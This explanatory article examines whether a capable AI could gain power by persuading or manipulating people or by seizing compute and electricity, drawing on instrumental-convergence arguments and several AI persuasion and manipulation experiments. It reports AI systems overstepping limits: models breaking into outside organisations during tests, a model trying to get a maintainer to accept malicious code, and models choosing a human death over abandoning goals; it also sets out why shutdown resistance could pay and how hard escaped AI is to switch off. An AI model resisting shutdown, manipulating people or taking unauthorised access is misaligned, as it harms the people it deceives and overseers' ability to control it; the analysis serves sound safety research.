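# Could a highly capable AI manipulate people or seize energy and compute? The evidence and the experts' disagreement

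## The scenario and Clark Barrett's view of it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an artificial intelligence gains lasting power over human affairs against the wishes of the people who built or operate it. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from humans, and less than a decade later another mathematician, Norbert Wiener, warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that people would not be able to stop them, as Veiga recounts in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). In 2023 more than 350 researchers and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, renewed the argument in September 2026 when he warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six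 months to a year. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line.

Most versions of the scenario involve a superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all mental tasks. Parts of the scenario require much less capability, and researchers can test those parts on existing systems.

### Two routes to power

Software can act only through whatever it connects to, so an AI would have to gain power through something else. One way is through people, who sign contracts, vote, move money, open locked doors and decide whether a server stays on. An AI that could change what enough of them believe or do would not need a body, and sometimes influencing one engineer with the right password might be enough. According to Fortune (2025), Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, warns that advanced models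 could persuade and even manipulate humans because they learn from human language and behaviour.

The other candidate is compute, the chips and data centres on which AI systems train and run, together with the electricity that powers them. More compute would let a system run more copies of itself, run them for longer or train a stronger successor. A system could take compute without physically seizing anything, since a stolen login to a cloud provider gives access to chips that someone else pays for. Researchers call it autonomous replication when an AI copies itself to other computers and keeps the copies running without human help. Such a system would no longer depend on its original operator. Electricity also matters because hospitals, water pumps and telephone networks stop without it. Veiga's list of the routes to catastrophe that experts have envisioned includes both the disruption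 of food, energy and communications networks and the manipulation of governments into conflict.

The two routes also feed each other. A persuaded employee can hand over a login, and stolen compute can run a great many conversations.

Persuasion, here, covers any change in what people believe or do that is brought about by communication, whether or not the persuader is open about it. Manipulation is narrower and covers only influence that works by deceiving people, hiding its aim or exploiting their weaknesses. A chatbot persuades a voter when it gives accurate reasons to support a tax, and it manipulates a lonely technician when it feigns friendship for several weeks to get them to restart a server. The distinction matters less than one might expect to whether an AI could gain power, because honest argument or a fair offer of payment could win it much of the help it needs. It matters more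 when interpreting experiments. A test of how far a chatbot shifts opinion is evidence of its ability to influence people, honestly or through manipulation, but not evidence that it would deceive anyone unprompted.

To stop AI from exploiting people's weaknesses, Skladany (2025), in *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, proposes a ban on training data that would teach models about them. If Bengio is right that models learn to persuade from ordinary human language and behaviour, it is hard to see how such a ban could be limited.

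### Why an AI would seek either

Saying that an AI "wants" power is shorthand for the claim that it selects actions by how well they serve some goal, and that power serves nearly every goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this case in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Under this idea, called instrumental convergence, almost any final goal gives an AI reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown, because both help it achieve that goal. The stock example, used in press explainers such as The Week's *AI*, is an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible, which commandeers everything people have and treats their attempts to stop it as an obstacle.

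A little arithmetic shows how the argument works. Suppose a system's only goal is paper clips. It would make 1,000 today if it ran undisturbed, and there is a 20 per cent chance that someone switches it off before it starts. Its expected output is 800. If it disables the switch, the figure rises to 1,000. In general, let *q* be the chance of shutdown, *V*(on) the value the system achieves if it keeps running, *V*(off) the value if it does not, and *c* the cost of preventing the shutdown. Resistance pays whenever

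*q* × (*V*(on) − *V*(off)) > *c*.

Here the left side comes to 200 paper clips, so the system gains by resisting as long as the effort reduces its output by fewer than 200. The same inequality applies if the goal is to produce mathematical proofs or cure patients. The reasoning also extends to acquiring a second factory or data centre, since either would raise output. Prothom Alo's *Will AI really destroy humanity?* reports that Bengio told an audience in 2023 that people would be in trouble once machines had a self-preservation goal. If Omohundro and Bostrom are right, that goal would follow from whatever other goal the machine had, without anyone having to install it.

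The main objection is that this describes an ideal agent that holds a fixed goal and ranks every available action only by its effect on that goal. Developers do not build language models that way. They train a network to predict human text and then adjust it by rewarding answers and actions that people or automatic checks rate well. The trained model has many learned habits, many of them from human writing, but training does not guarantee that it has a single goal, let alone one it pursues for months. It may finish its task and stop, or never take the off switch into account. It may also have learned the norm against tampering with off switches, in which case *c* is very large. The Week cites experts who consider the fear of machines developing a will of their own overblown. In ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on OpenAI's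 Frontier Risk Council, dismisses the doomsday arguments as science fiction and says they help the leading laboratories recruit.

The objection succeeds against the claim that instrumental convergence is a law of nature. It is less effective against the more modest claim that training could push models some way towards the ideal agent. Developers reward agents for finishing long jobs, and an agent that finds its way around a missing permission will finish more jobs than one that gives up. Whether that pressure produces a general tendency to gather resources depends on the particular training method, and reasoning alone cannot settle it.

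Some experimental evidence counts against the view that trained models cannot behave like Omohundro's agents. In the remarks Fortune reported in 2025, Bengio said that models forced to choose between abandoning their given goals and causing a human death might, in some circumstances, choose the death. But an agent that gets stuck in ordinary work can report the problem, so results from a forced choice between two outcomes don't show how often the behaviour would occur there.

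### Capability, disposition, opportunity

To gain power by either route, an AI must be able to do what the scenario requires (capability), actually try to do it (disposition), and be in surroundings that let it succeed (opportunity). A model that could talk a bank clerk into a transfer but never tries poses no takeover risk by itself. Neither does one that constantly tries and fails, or one that succeeds inside a sealed test environment with no connection to a real bank.

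Evidence on one condition reveals little about the others, and much confusion in public debate comes from assuming otherwise. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which drew on guidance from more than 100 independent experts, bears mainly on capability. It found early signs of some relevant abilities in current systems, though not at levels that could enable a loss of control, and described the likelihood, nature and timing of that risk as "unusually ambiguous". Developers shape disposition, well or badly, through training. The philosopher Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, treats it as a technical problem whose solution can be sketched, rather than regarding the drive for power as either inevitable or imaginary.

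*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could at present cut the power to an escaped AI both quickly and lawfully. People tend to overlook this when they consider opportunity, usually because they assume someone would pull the plug. The paper considers the case in which a shutdown would be most wanted, a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that the authorities can identify. Even then, officials might struggle to locate the machines, and they would face several unsettled legal questions. On-site backup power has also kept data centres running in two recent events when the grid connection failed. Most of these difficulties would disappear if the company were willing and able to switch off its own servers, so they matter mainly when the company refuses or the AI is running on someone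 else's machines.

### Misuse and loss of control

Doomsday scenarios fall into two broad types, misuse and loss of control, and the three conditions help show why they require different evidence. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI as a tool. Veiga gives several examples, including a cyberattack on about 30 companies and government agencies in which hackers, very likely from a Chinese state-sponsored group, used Anthropic's models. Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can stop or correct them.

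In misuse, a person supplies the disposition to cause harm. A model might try to defraud a pensioner, for example, because a fraudster told it to. The only other conditions are capability and opportunity, and both have clearly existed for fraud and hacking for some time. Loss of control requires all three conditions, and the disposition must arise in the system itself. Arguments about instrumental convergence therefore matter for loss of control but hardly at all for misuse. According to ABC News, many AI researchers think the danger lies in people, nations or groups using AI against their adversaries. Someone can hold that view and still think Omohundro's argument is worthless.

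Some real events will involve both misuse and loss of control. For example, someone might release an agent to commit crimes and then lose control of it when it ignores an order to stop.

### Barrett's position

Clark Barrett is a research professor of computer science at Stanford University and co-directs the Stanford Center for AI Safety. He is a pioneer of satisfiability modulo theories, a method in which a program searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. Engineers use it to check designs by having the program search for any case in which a chip or a piece of software would break a stated rule. If the program proves that no such case exists, they have a guarantee, which successful tests alone don't provide. In the Future of Life Institute's short profile *Clark Barrett*, he says existential risk is one of the aspects of safety that the Stanford centre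 cares about, and he expects techniques for analysing and explaining the behaviour of complex AI systems to be crucial for reducing it.

Barrett states his view most fully in an undated interview with Thought Economics, which also interviewed Bostrom and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The interview probably dates from around the first half of 2025. The note on Barrett mentions a 2024 award, and Yampolskiy gives GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, as an example of a next-generation model. The three conversations may, however, have taken place at different times.

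Barrett calls the threat from superintelligence a highly speculative subject. He accepts that such a system could endanger humanity in some scenarios, but he considers that outcome highly uncertain and does not think it highly likely. He says artificial general intelligence, AI that roughly matches people across the board, could be a year away or a hundred, and he sees this uncertainty as a reason for caution. Among the risks of today's systems, he puts human misuse first, citing misinformation, fraud and the bypassing of security systems. When the interviewer raises cultural collapse, Barrett says it worries him more, particularly the prospect that people will come to depend on flawed AI agents and trust them.

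None of this deals with an AI that sets out to take electricity or computing power. Barrett comes closer to discussing manipulation when he says that social media and disinformation already influence people in extreme ways and that AI makes the problem worse. But he is describing influence from people and bad products, not from a scheming AI.

His remedy is AI that is safe by design. Developers would first ask what guarantees they can give about a system and then build it so that the guarantees hold. He says the large companies instead pour data into a model and find out afterwards what they have made. He concedes that nobody has yet produced a working prototype of the alternative. Yampolskiy, in the same interview, doubts that anyone can build one. He argues that mathematical verification works for static software but that no tools could do the same for systems that keep learning and improving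 themselves. He thinks a superintelligence could not be controlled at all, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) puts his p(doom), his estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, at 99 per cent or higher.

Yampolskiy's objection is strongest against a system that rewrites itself. A model that no longer changes after training gives verifiers a fixed object to check. The harder problem, which verification specialists know from simpler software, is stating the rule the system must follow. An engineer can write in formal logic that two trains must never occupy the same stretch of track, but nobody knows how to write in that form that a chatbot must never manipulate its user.

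Barrett's description of language models as fixed objects has become dated. In the interview, he called the models of the time "essentially passive objects". In his account, a model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine its responses, do not change. The model takes an input, runs a calculation and returns an output, without real memory or reflection. He thought general intelligence would evolve, react and act as an agent.

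Today's agents are usually the same sort of network run in a loop. A program passes the model a task, the model replies with a command, the program runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the job is done or someone intervenes. The weights typically stay fixed throughout, so the static part of Barrett's description still holds, although agents now keep a kind of memory outside the network, in notes and files that they write and later read. The word "passive" no longer fits. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes breathtaking leaps in autonomy within a single year. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, and days later Anthropic reported that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. As Veiga notes, people had disabled some of the guardrails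 in these cases, so the testers provided part of the opportunity, but the intrusions went beyond what anyone had asked for.

This weakens Barrett's view only somewhat, because he used passivity to distinguish language models from general intelligence, not to estimate the danger. He was also already uneasy about agents, and complained that he could not convince companies that putting a language model on their web pages without human oversight was a bad idea. Still, existing systems have largely lost one of the features that, for him, separated them from general intelligence, and his estimate from about 2025 does not necessarily apply to the end of 2026.

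### Unrealistic today, impossible to rule out

Barrett thinks the danger is not highly likely but still calls for preparation. This puts him between people like Yampolskiy and sceptics such as the supporters of "AI as Normal Technology". Another sceptic, a RAND researcher writing in Scientific American, describes starting from the hypothesis that no scenario makes AI conclusively an extinction threat. Barrett's position is coherent, as an example with invented numbers shows.

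Suppose that in a given year there is a 2 per cent chance that some AI system has the capability to seize power, a 10 per cent chance that a system with the capability would try, and a 10 per cent chance that its surroundings would let an attempt succeed. The chance that all three hold is 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000. It would be fair to call that unrealistic now. If the chance of capability rose to 80 per cent and the other two stayed the same, the result would be 0.008, or one in 125, which is forty times as high. The other two might also rise, since a more capable system will find openings that a weaker one misses. Ruling the scenario out would require showing that one of the three chances is zero and will remain so.

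The same calculation can also reflect high uncertainty. Suppose capability is 80 per cent and opportunity is 10 per cent, but the chance of a system trying could be anywhere from one in 1,000 to one in two. The result then ranges from one in 12,500 to one in 25. Few people would call even the top of that range, 4 per cent, highly likely, and the bottom is 500 times lower. Better evidence about disposition would narrow the range more than better evidence about capability or opportunity.

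## AI against debate champions and professional canvassers

An AI would have to be good at changing people's minds to gain power through them. Researchers can measure this ability in existing models by having the models argue with volunteers. These experiments test only capability, because the researchers choose the goal and instruct the model to pursue it.

Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, argued that AI might come to out-persuade people because it can draft many replies and send whichever looks most persuasive, never tires, and has no reputation to lose. Early experiments gave mixed results. According to eWeek's *'Fascinating and Terrifying'*, OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 beat its human opponents in 64 per cent of debates in an experiment with 900 participants, and did best when it could tailor its arguments to the individual. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B,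 an open model from Meta, met 20 experienced debaters in 100 formal debates and won about half of them (51.2 per cent), according to the judges. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 in which AI was about as persuasive as humans on average. The results varied widely with the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

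### Four experiments with expert opponents

Few of the human persuaders in that early work were experts with a strong reason to win. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, sought the best persuaders they could hire. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. They recruited 6,923 adults through Prolific, an online platform for research studies, and paid them about £12 an hour. Participants held 18,978 text conversations, each with an AI or a human persuader, and the researchers did not tell them which.

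The 295 human persuaders included randomly chosen members of the public, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament run by the researchers, and experts. The experts were world championship debaters and, in the third experiment, 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, received the issues a week in advance and competed for prizes, and the experts could win cash bonuses of £1,000. The AI models came from OpenAI (GPT-5.4 and ChatGPT-4o), Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro), xAI (Grok 4.20) and Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.1), and all of them now have stronger successors.

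The first three experiments used ten statements about British policy, each of which included a drawback. One was that Britain should keep the monarchy, even though it is expensive and the head of state is unelected. Another was that Britain should back a peace deal in which Ukraine gives up some territory. Participants rated their agreement on three scales from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers averaged the three ratings. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The researchers measured a persuader's effect as how many percentage points closer to the assigned position its listeners ended up than the control group, after adjusting for initial ratings.

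The canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points (95 per cent confidence interval 5.4 to 8.5). AI moved it 5.9 points more (4.3 to 7.5), or nearly 13 in all. Someone who started slightly opposed, at 45, would on average finish slightly in favour, at 58, after talking to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's lead over the champion debaters at about 5 points. In the first two experiments, more participants dropped out of conversations with humans than with AI, which could have distorted the comparison. The researchers recalculated the lead under assumptions about the dropouts that were unfavourable to AI, and AI was still more persuasive.

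They then tried to find out where the lead came from. They gave the debaters a coaching tool with which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them, go over their past performance and see what it would have written at key moments. The unrestricted AI still won. The team also handicapped some of the models to match the debaters' averages, 51 words per message and 92 seconds per reply. Because models follow instructions about length only loosely, the researchers reset the target every day. If *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* the model's average so far and *p* the share of the planned conversations already collected, the new target is

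(*E* − *p* × *M*) / (1 − *p*).

If the model has averaged 61 words at the halfway point, its target for the second half is (51 − 0.5 × 61) / 0.5 = 41 words, which brings the overall average back to 51. The coached debaters matched this slower, terser AI.

The handicap cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted how far opinion moved. Once the researchers controlled for it, the remaining difference between AI and humans was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come largely from how much relevant material it can produce in a quarter of an hour, rather than from any special insight into people. This is not conclusive, because the handicap also changed the length and speed of replies, and long replies may persuade partly by looking thorough. Participants'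 ratings fit the explanation. They rated the handicapped AI almost 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, but found it more human.

If the AI wins by supplying more information, its advantage may be limited by how fast people can read. But nobody would impose the handicap on an AI outside a laboratory, so its lead over human experts still matters in a takeover scenario, whatever the cause.

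### Real money and real signatures

Participants give up nothing by moving a slider, so the fourth experiment measured behaviour. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from Appco UK, whose team had raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The researchers instructed the model to rely on concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

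In the version of the study published in June 2026, people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.4 pence more than the control group (0.0 to 12.8), and people who had talked to the AI gave 17.2 pence more (11.3 to 23.1). These figures are the source of the widely repeated finding that AI was nearly three times as effective. Hackenburg and colleagues revised the study in November, and the figures are now 6.6 pence for canvassers and 21.3 pence for the AI, a ratio of more than three. The ratio is unreliable in both versions. The canvassers' effect was barely distinguishable from zero in June, and dividing by such an uncertain number can produce almost any multiple. The difference between the two effects is a better guide, and in the June version it was 10.8 pence (6.4 to 15.1). More people gave something after talking to the AI than after talking to a canvasser, and those who gave also gave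 more.

The canvassers had to type, which is not how they usually raise money. The researchers accept that humans might do better by voice or face to face, where rapport matters more, but they point to earlier experiments in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text. Those results give some reassurance that the comparison was fair, although watching a recorded video is very different from talking to someone face to face.

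An earlier study by many of the same people suggests why behaviour and opinion should be considered separately. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required participants to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation. A conversation with the AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first of two experiments and by 19.7 in the second.

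The researchers found no sign that the conversations that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation was 0.05. With only 15 data points, they could have missed a moderate relationship, but other results support the finding. Of eight strategies in the second experiment, packing the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at collecting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The best strategy for collecting signatures, an instruction to combine all the other techniques as needed, raised signing by 23.7 points. AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but it collected its extra signatures mainly from people who already did.

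If that pattern holds more widely, an AI that needed human help would do better to find people already inclined to help than to persuade its opponents. An experiment that measures only opinions would not detect this.

### What makes a model persuasive

The idea of arguing by weight of facts came from a larger experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). The researchers had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, then checked 466,769 of the models' claims. They mainly wanted to separate the factors that might make a model more persuasive, starting with the model's size.

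Persuasiveness rose slowly with model size. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training added about 1.59 points, so a hundredfold increase added only 3.2. The researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness among commercial models, which each developer had trained further in its own way. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points, although the researchers believed they were equally large. A few months of further training by the developer had therefore done more for persuasion than a hundredfold increase in computing power would be expected to do.

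The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. Using 56,283 earlier conversations, they trained a second model to predict how far a reply would move the reader. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one with the highest predicted effect, much as Burtell and Woodside had imagined. This added 2.3 points to the open models' persuasive effect. It raised Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations made no reliable difference. The Llama result is the study's most worrying for misuse, because a company's safeguards on its best model don't apply to a small model that anybody can download and retrain.

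A model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. A model instructed simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, while one instructed to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Each additional factual claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as reframing the argument in terms of the reader's moral values, were less effective than the simple instruction to be persuasive.

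Personalisation, a common public worry, added only 0.4 points on average and never more than one. The models in these tests had the participant's initial opinion, a short explanation of it and, in some versions, details such as age, gender and party. An assistant that has talked to someone every day for a year would have far more information, so the result counts against the fear of targeting by demographic profile but is little evidence of how well an assistant could exploit what it learns about a person over time.

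The most persuasive models were often less accurate. Across the study, 81 per cent of claims were accurate by the researchers' measure. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure was 78 per cent under other instructions and 62 per cent when it had to argue from facts, apparently because a model pushed to produce many facts soon runs out of accurate ones. The researchers estimated that an AI with every persuasive advantage they tested would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30 per cent of that AI's claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

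### From persuasion to manipulation

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation by whether people get reasons that they can inspect and reject. Simon stops short of concluding that AI can manipulate people. The experiments fall between persuasion and manipulation by this test. The models gave reasons, but hardly anyone could inspect 37 claims in 14 minutes, and some of the claims were false.

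It is less clear whether the falsehoods themselves helped persuade people. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues instructed one model to make facts up, and it became no more persuasive. Across the other conditions, false claims did not add to persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. They take this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of making many claims. But the fabrication test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. So there is good evidence that a model can persuade people while being careless with the truth, but very little on how well it would persuade them through deliberate deception.

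Participants had also agreed to talk in exchange for pay. Simon thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them, and Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because volunteers have already agreed to give their attention to long conversations. In one American campaign that used chatbots to text voters in 2026, only 1.7 per cent of the people it targeted replied, and between a tenth and a fifth of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 1,000 voters, 17 would reply and two or three would stay that long. Even if each of those two or three moved by 13 points, the average opinion of the thousand would shift by less than a twentieth of a point. Simon also cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the price of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods, which is a useful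 saving for a campaign but not a revolutionary one.

Hackenburg and colleagues make much the same point in the 2026 study, writing that the conditions under which AI persuaded best are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey, and that logins and identity checks may keep an AI from reaching its targets at all. They are less hopeful that people will learn to dismiss arguments they recognise as machine-made, because labelling a message as AI-generated has not been found to reduce its effect.

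This is strong evidence against AI swinging an electorate through conversation. It is weaker evidence against an AI succeeding when it needs only one engineer with the right password. An AI that can send 10,000 messages at almost no cost can tolerate a reply rate of 1.7 per cent, provided that any one of several people could give it what it needs. An assistant that already works alongside the engineer does not need to win their attention.

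The small stakes are a more serious limitation. A participant who gave away the whole bonus lost only £1, to a charity that most people would consider a good cause, and signing a petition against nuclear weapons is no sacrifice for someone who opposes them. "AI as Normal Technology" predicted that AI would not do much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest, and neither of these acts fits that description. An employee who handed over a company's login could lose their job. No experiment here involves stakes close to that, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve one that did. The researchers say that effects may differ for large donations, votes or decisions about health.

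Persuasion also fades. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The November revision of the 2026 study includes a September follow-up in which an effect of 12.9 points had fallen to 1.9 and no effect on donations remained. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) suggests that spreading covert persuasion over weeks may not solve the problem. Fading matters a great deal if the aim is to change how people vote in six months, but much less if the aim is a single act, such as getting a technician to restart a server, because a later change of mind cannot undo it.

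Studies of paid volunteers cannot show whether a model would, without being told to, try to persuade someone who had not agreed to take part. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that during a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026, a model took unauthorised steps, including trying to persuade the human maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The model needed no interest in power to try this, because the maintainer was an obstacle to completing its task. We cannot tell from a single case how often models do this or how often it would work, but this maintainer had not volunteered, and accepting the code would have harmed the project.

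## Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Outside paid experiments, most people use a chatbot to plan a trip or look something up. A company that controls a chatbot could still slip an argument into those conversations, and so could an AI with its own aims. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok did something like this, though very clumsily, when it began adding claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to replies about baseball and sinus treatments.

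*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* tested a subtler form of persuasion. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla, of Columbia and Yale, built their own chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for about three months. The chatbot secretly argued against some of these voters' views on an economic policy.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The chatbot resembled a commercial product, with web search, voice and file upload. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user chose the advanced setting, Claude Sonnet 5. People had four weeks to get used to the chatbot before the researchers randomly divided the 3,160 active users into three groups.

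The policy was universal basic income, a regular, unconditional government payment to every person. The researchers chose it because few Americans have firm views about it and it can be brought up naturally in conversations about work, money or automation.

For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's existing view of basic income. If the user was neutral, it was assigned at random to argue for or against. It had to wait for an opening and add only a sentence or two, at most once per conversation. A second group of 1,106 used the same chatbot without the instruction. The remaining 632 also used the unmodified chatbot for eight weeks, but during the final survey they had one conversation with a bot that openly argued against their view. The first two groups talked to the survey bot about autumn instead. The researchers paid participants in all three groups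 $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

The covert treatment was manipulation in the sense used here, because it hid its aim, even when every sentence was true.

Participants rated their agreement with three statements about basic income on five-point scales. To express the results in percentage points, the researchers treated the statement about a payment of $1,500 a month as an imaginary ballot measure. They counted supporters as yes votes and everyone neutral or opposed as no votes.

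Eight weeks of covert argument moved this vote by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95 per cent confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). On the full scale, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical distance of people's answers from the average). The researchers call the covert effect on the full scale statistically significant, but it is significant only on a one-sided test, which they had chosen in advance and which tests only for movement in the expected direction. The ordinary 95 per cent interval for that effect just touches zero, and weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect. The covert campaign therefore had a small effect at best, and possibly none.

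### Why it moved so few people

The chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. It raised basic income in about 3.4 per cent of the covert group's conversations. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the group to encounter the topic, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end 60 per cent had encountered the topic, though only 44 per cent had received an argument for the side the chatbot was supposed to take.

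The mentions were also unevenly spread. Users in the covert group held about 65 conversations each, so if every conversation had had the same 3.4 per cent chance of including a mention, nearly nine in ten people would have seen at least one. Some people evidently talk to a chatbot about money and work much more often than others do.

Low exposure explains only part of the gap between the average effect in the covert group (0.034) and the effect of the open conversation (0.36). Among people who answered the final survey, being in the covert group raised the chance of receiving the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came through those arguments, the effect on people who received one was 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.07. That is about twice the group average but only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

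Timing may account for another factor of two. People in the open group answered the questions right after their conversation, whereas people in the covert group might have last read about basic income weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had an opening for the argument within 24 hours of the final survey, the estimated effect of receiving it was 0.14. This estimate is less reliable because the users determined when the openings arose.

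That leaves a factor of about 2.6 between 0.14 and 0.36, and the most obvious explanation is that the covert arguments were weaker. Sentences that named basic income totalled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Repetition did not seem to make up for this. The third of users whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for persuasion received 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further. But a difference of about one persuasive conversation is a weak test of repetition.

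The models were able to persuade people. In a separate test, the researchers had them openly discuss basic income with paid volunteers, and DeepSeek moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude by 0.82. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven leading models in experiments with 19,145 people and found Claude models the most persuasive.

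A smaller trial on the same platform helps separate the effect of hiding the chatbot's aim from the effect of the topic rarely coming up. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot that either argued covertly that social media is good for mental health or gave a balanced account. The covert version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, about half the effect of the open conversation on basic income. The effect had fallen to 0.10 three weeks later and to 0.03 by the final survey. The comparison is rough because the topics differ, but the chatbot could clearly persuade people while hiding its aim when the subject was sure to come up.

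A third possible explanation for the small effect is that users resisted the covert persuasion. Users in the covert group were slightly more likely than the unmodified chatbot's users to say that it was biased and trying to persuade them, by 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't detectably differ in how much they trusted it or how many messages they sent. Suspicion is probably not the main reason for the small effect, because people found the open bot far more obviously persuasive, by 1.55 standard deviations, and it still shifted their views ten times as far. People with stronger initial views also didn't resist the covert arguments more than others did.

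Users' resistance to persuasion mainly hurts a company commercially. The researchers took the opening messages of covert conversations and generated new replies that argued openly. A model trained to predict which replies people prefer rated the covert reply above the open one in 67 per cent of the pairs. A company could make its chatbot push harder, but would risk annoying users and getting caught.

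The experiment does not rule out a larger effect from a stronger covert campaign. The researchers deliberately gave the models a restrained instruction and did not retrain them to persuade. But persuasion was easier than it would usually be, because opinion on the topic should move readily and payment kept people talking. The researchers planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 21-point effect lasted.

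### Manipulative tactics and whether they work

Passing remarks about basic income are a mild form of manipulation. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, tested harsher tactics in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They ran nine studies of the company's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky investment fund, or chose between two invented health supplements.

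About a third of the participants read one-sided arguments on cards. The others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, which had a hidden aim, such as winning support for the policy or getting the person to favour the risky fund. One version of the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics. The other had the aim without those instructions, and was told not to invent misinformation or deceive.

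A second AI model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, exaggerated fears, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent of replies from the model given only an aim. These rates are approximate, because the judging model was 95 per cent accurate on clear examples but only 57 per cent accurate on difficult ones. The same model judged both versions, so the difference between the rates is more reliable than either rate alone.

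The next table gives the outcomes, calculated from the study's raw counts. The first three rows cover only people who initially leaned the other way. The last three show how many people committed what they believed was real bonus money to their final choice.

| Outcome | Read cards | Model with an aim only | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance: changed preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
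| Health: changed preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Policy: donated to a matching cause | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: staked a bonus on their investments | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: gave up bonus for a trial supply | 10% | 10% | 11% |

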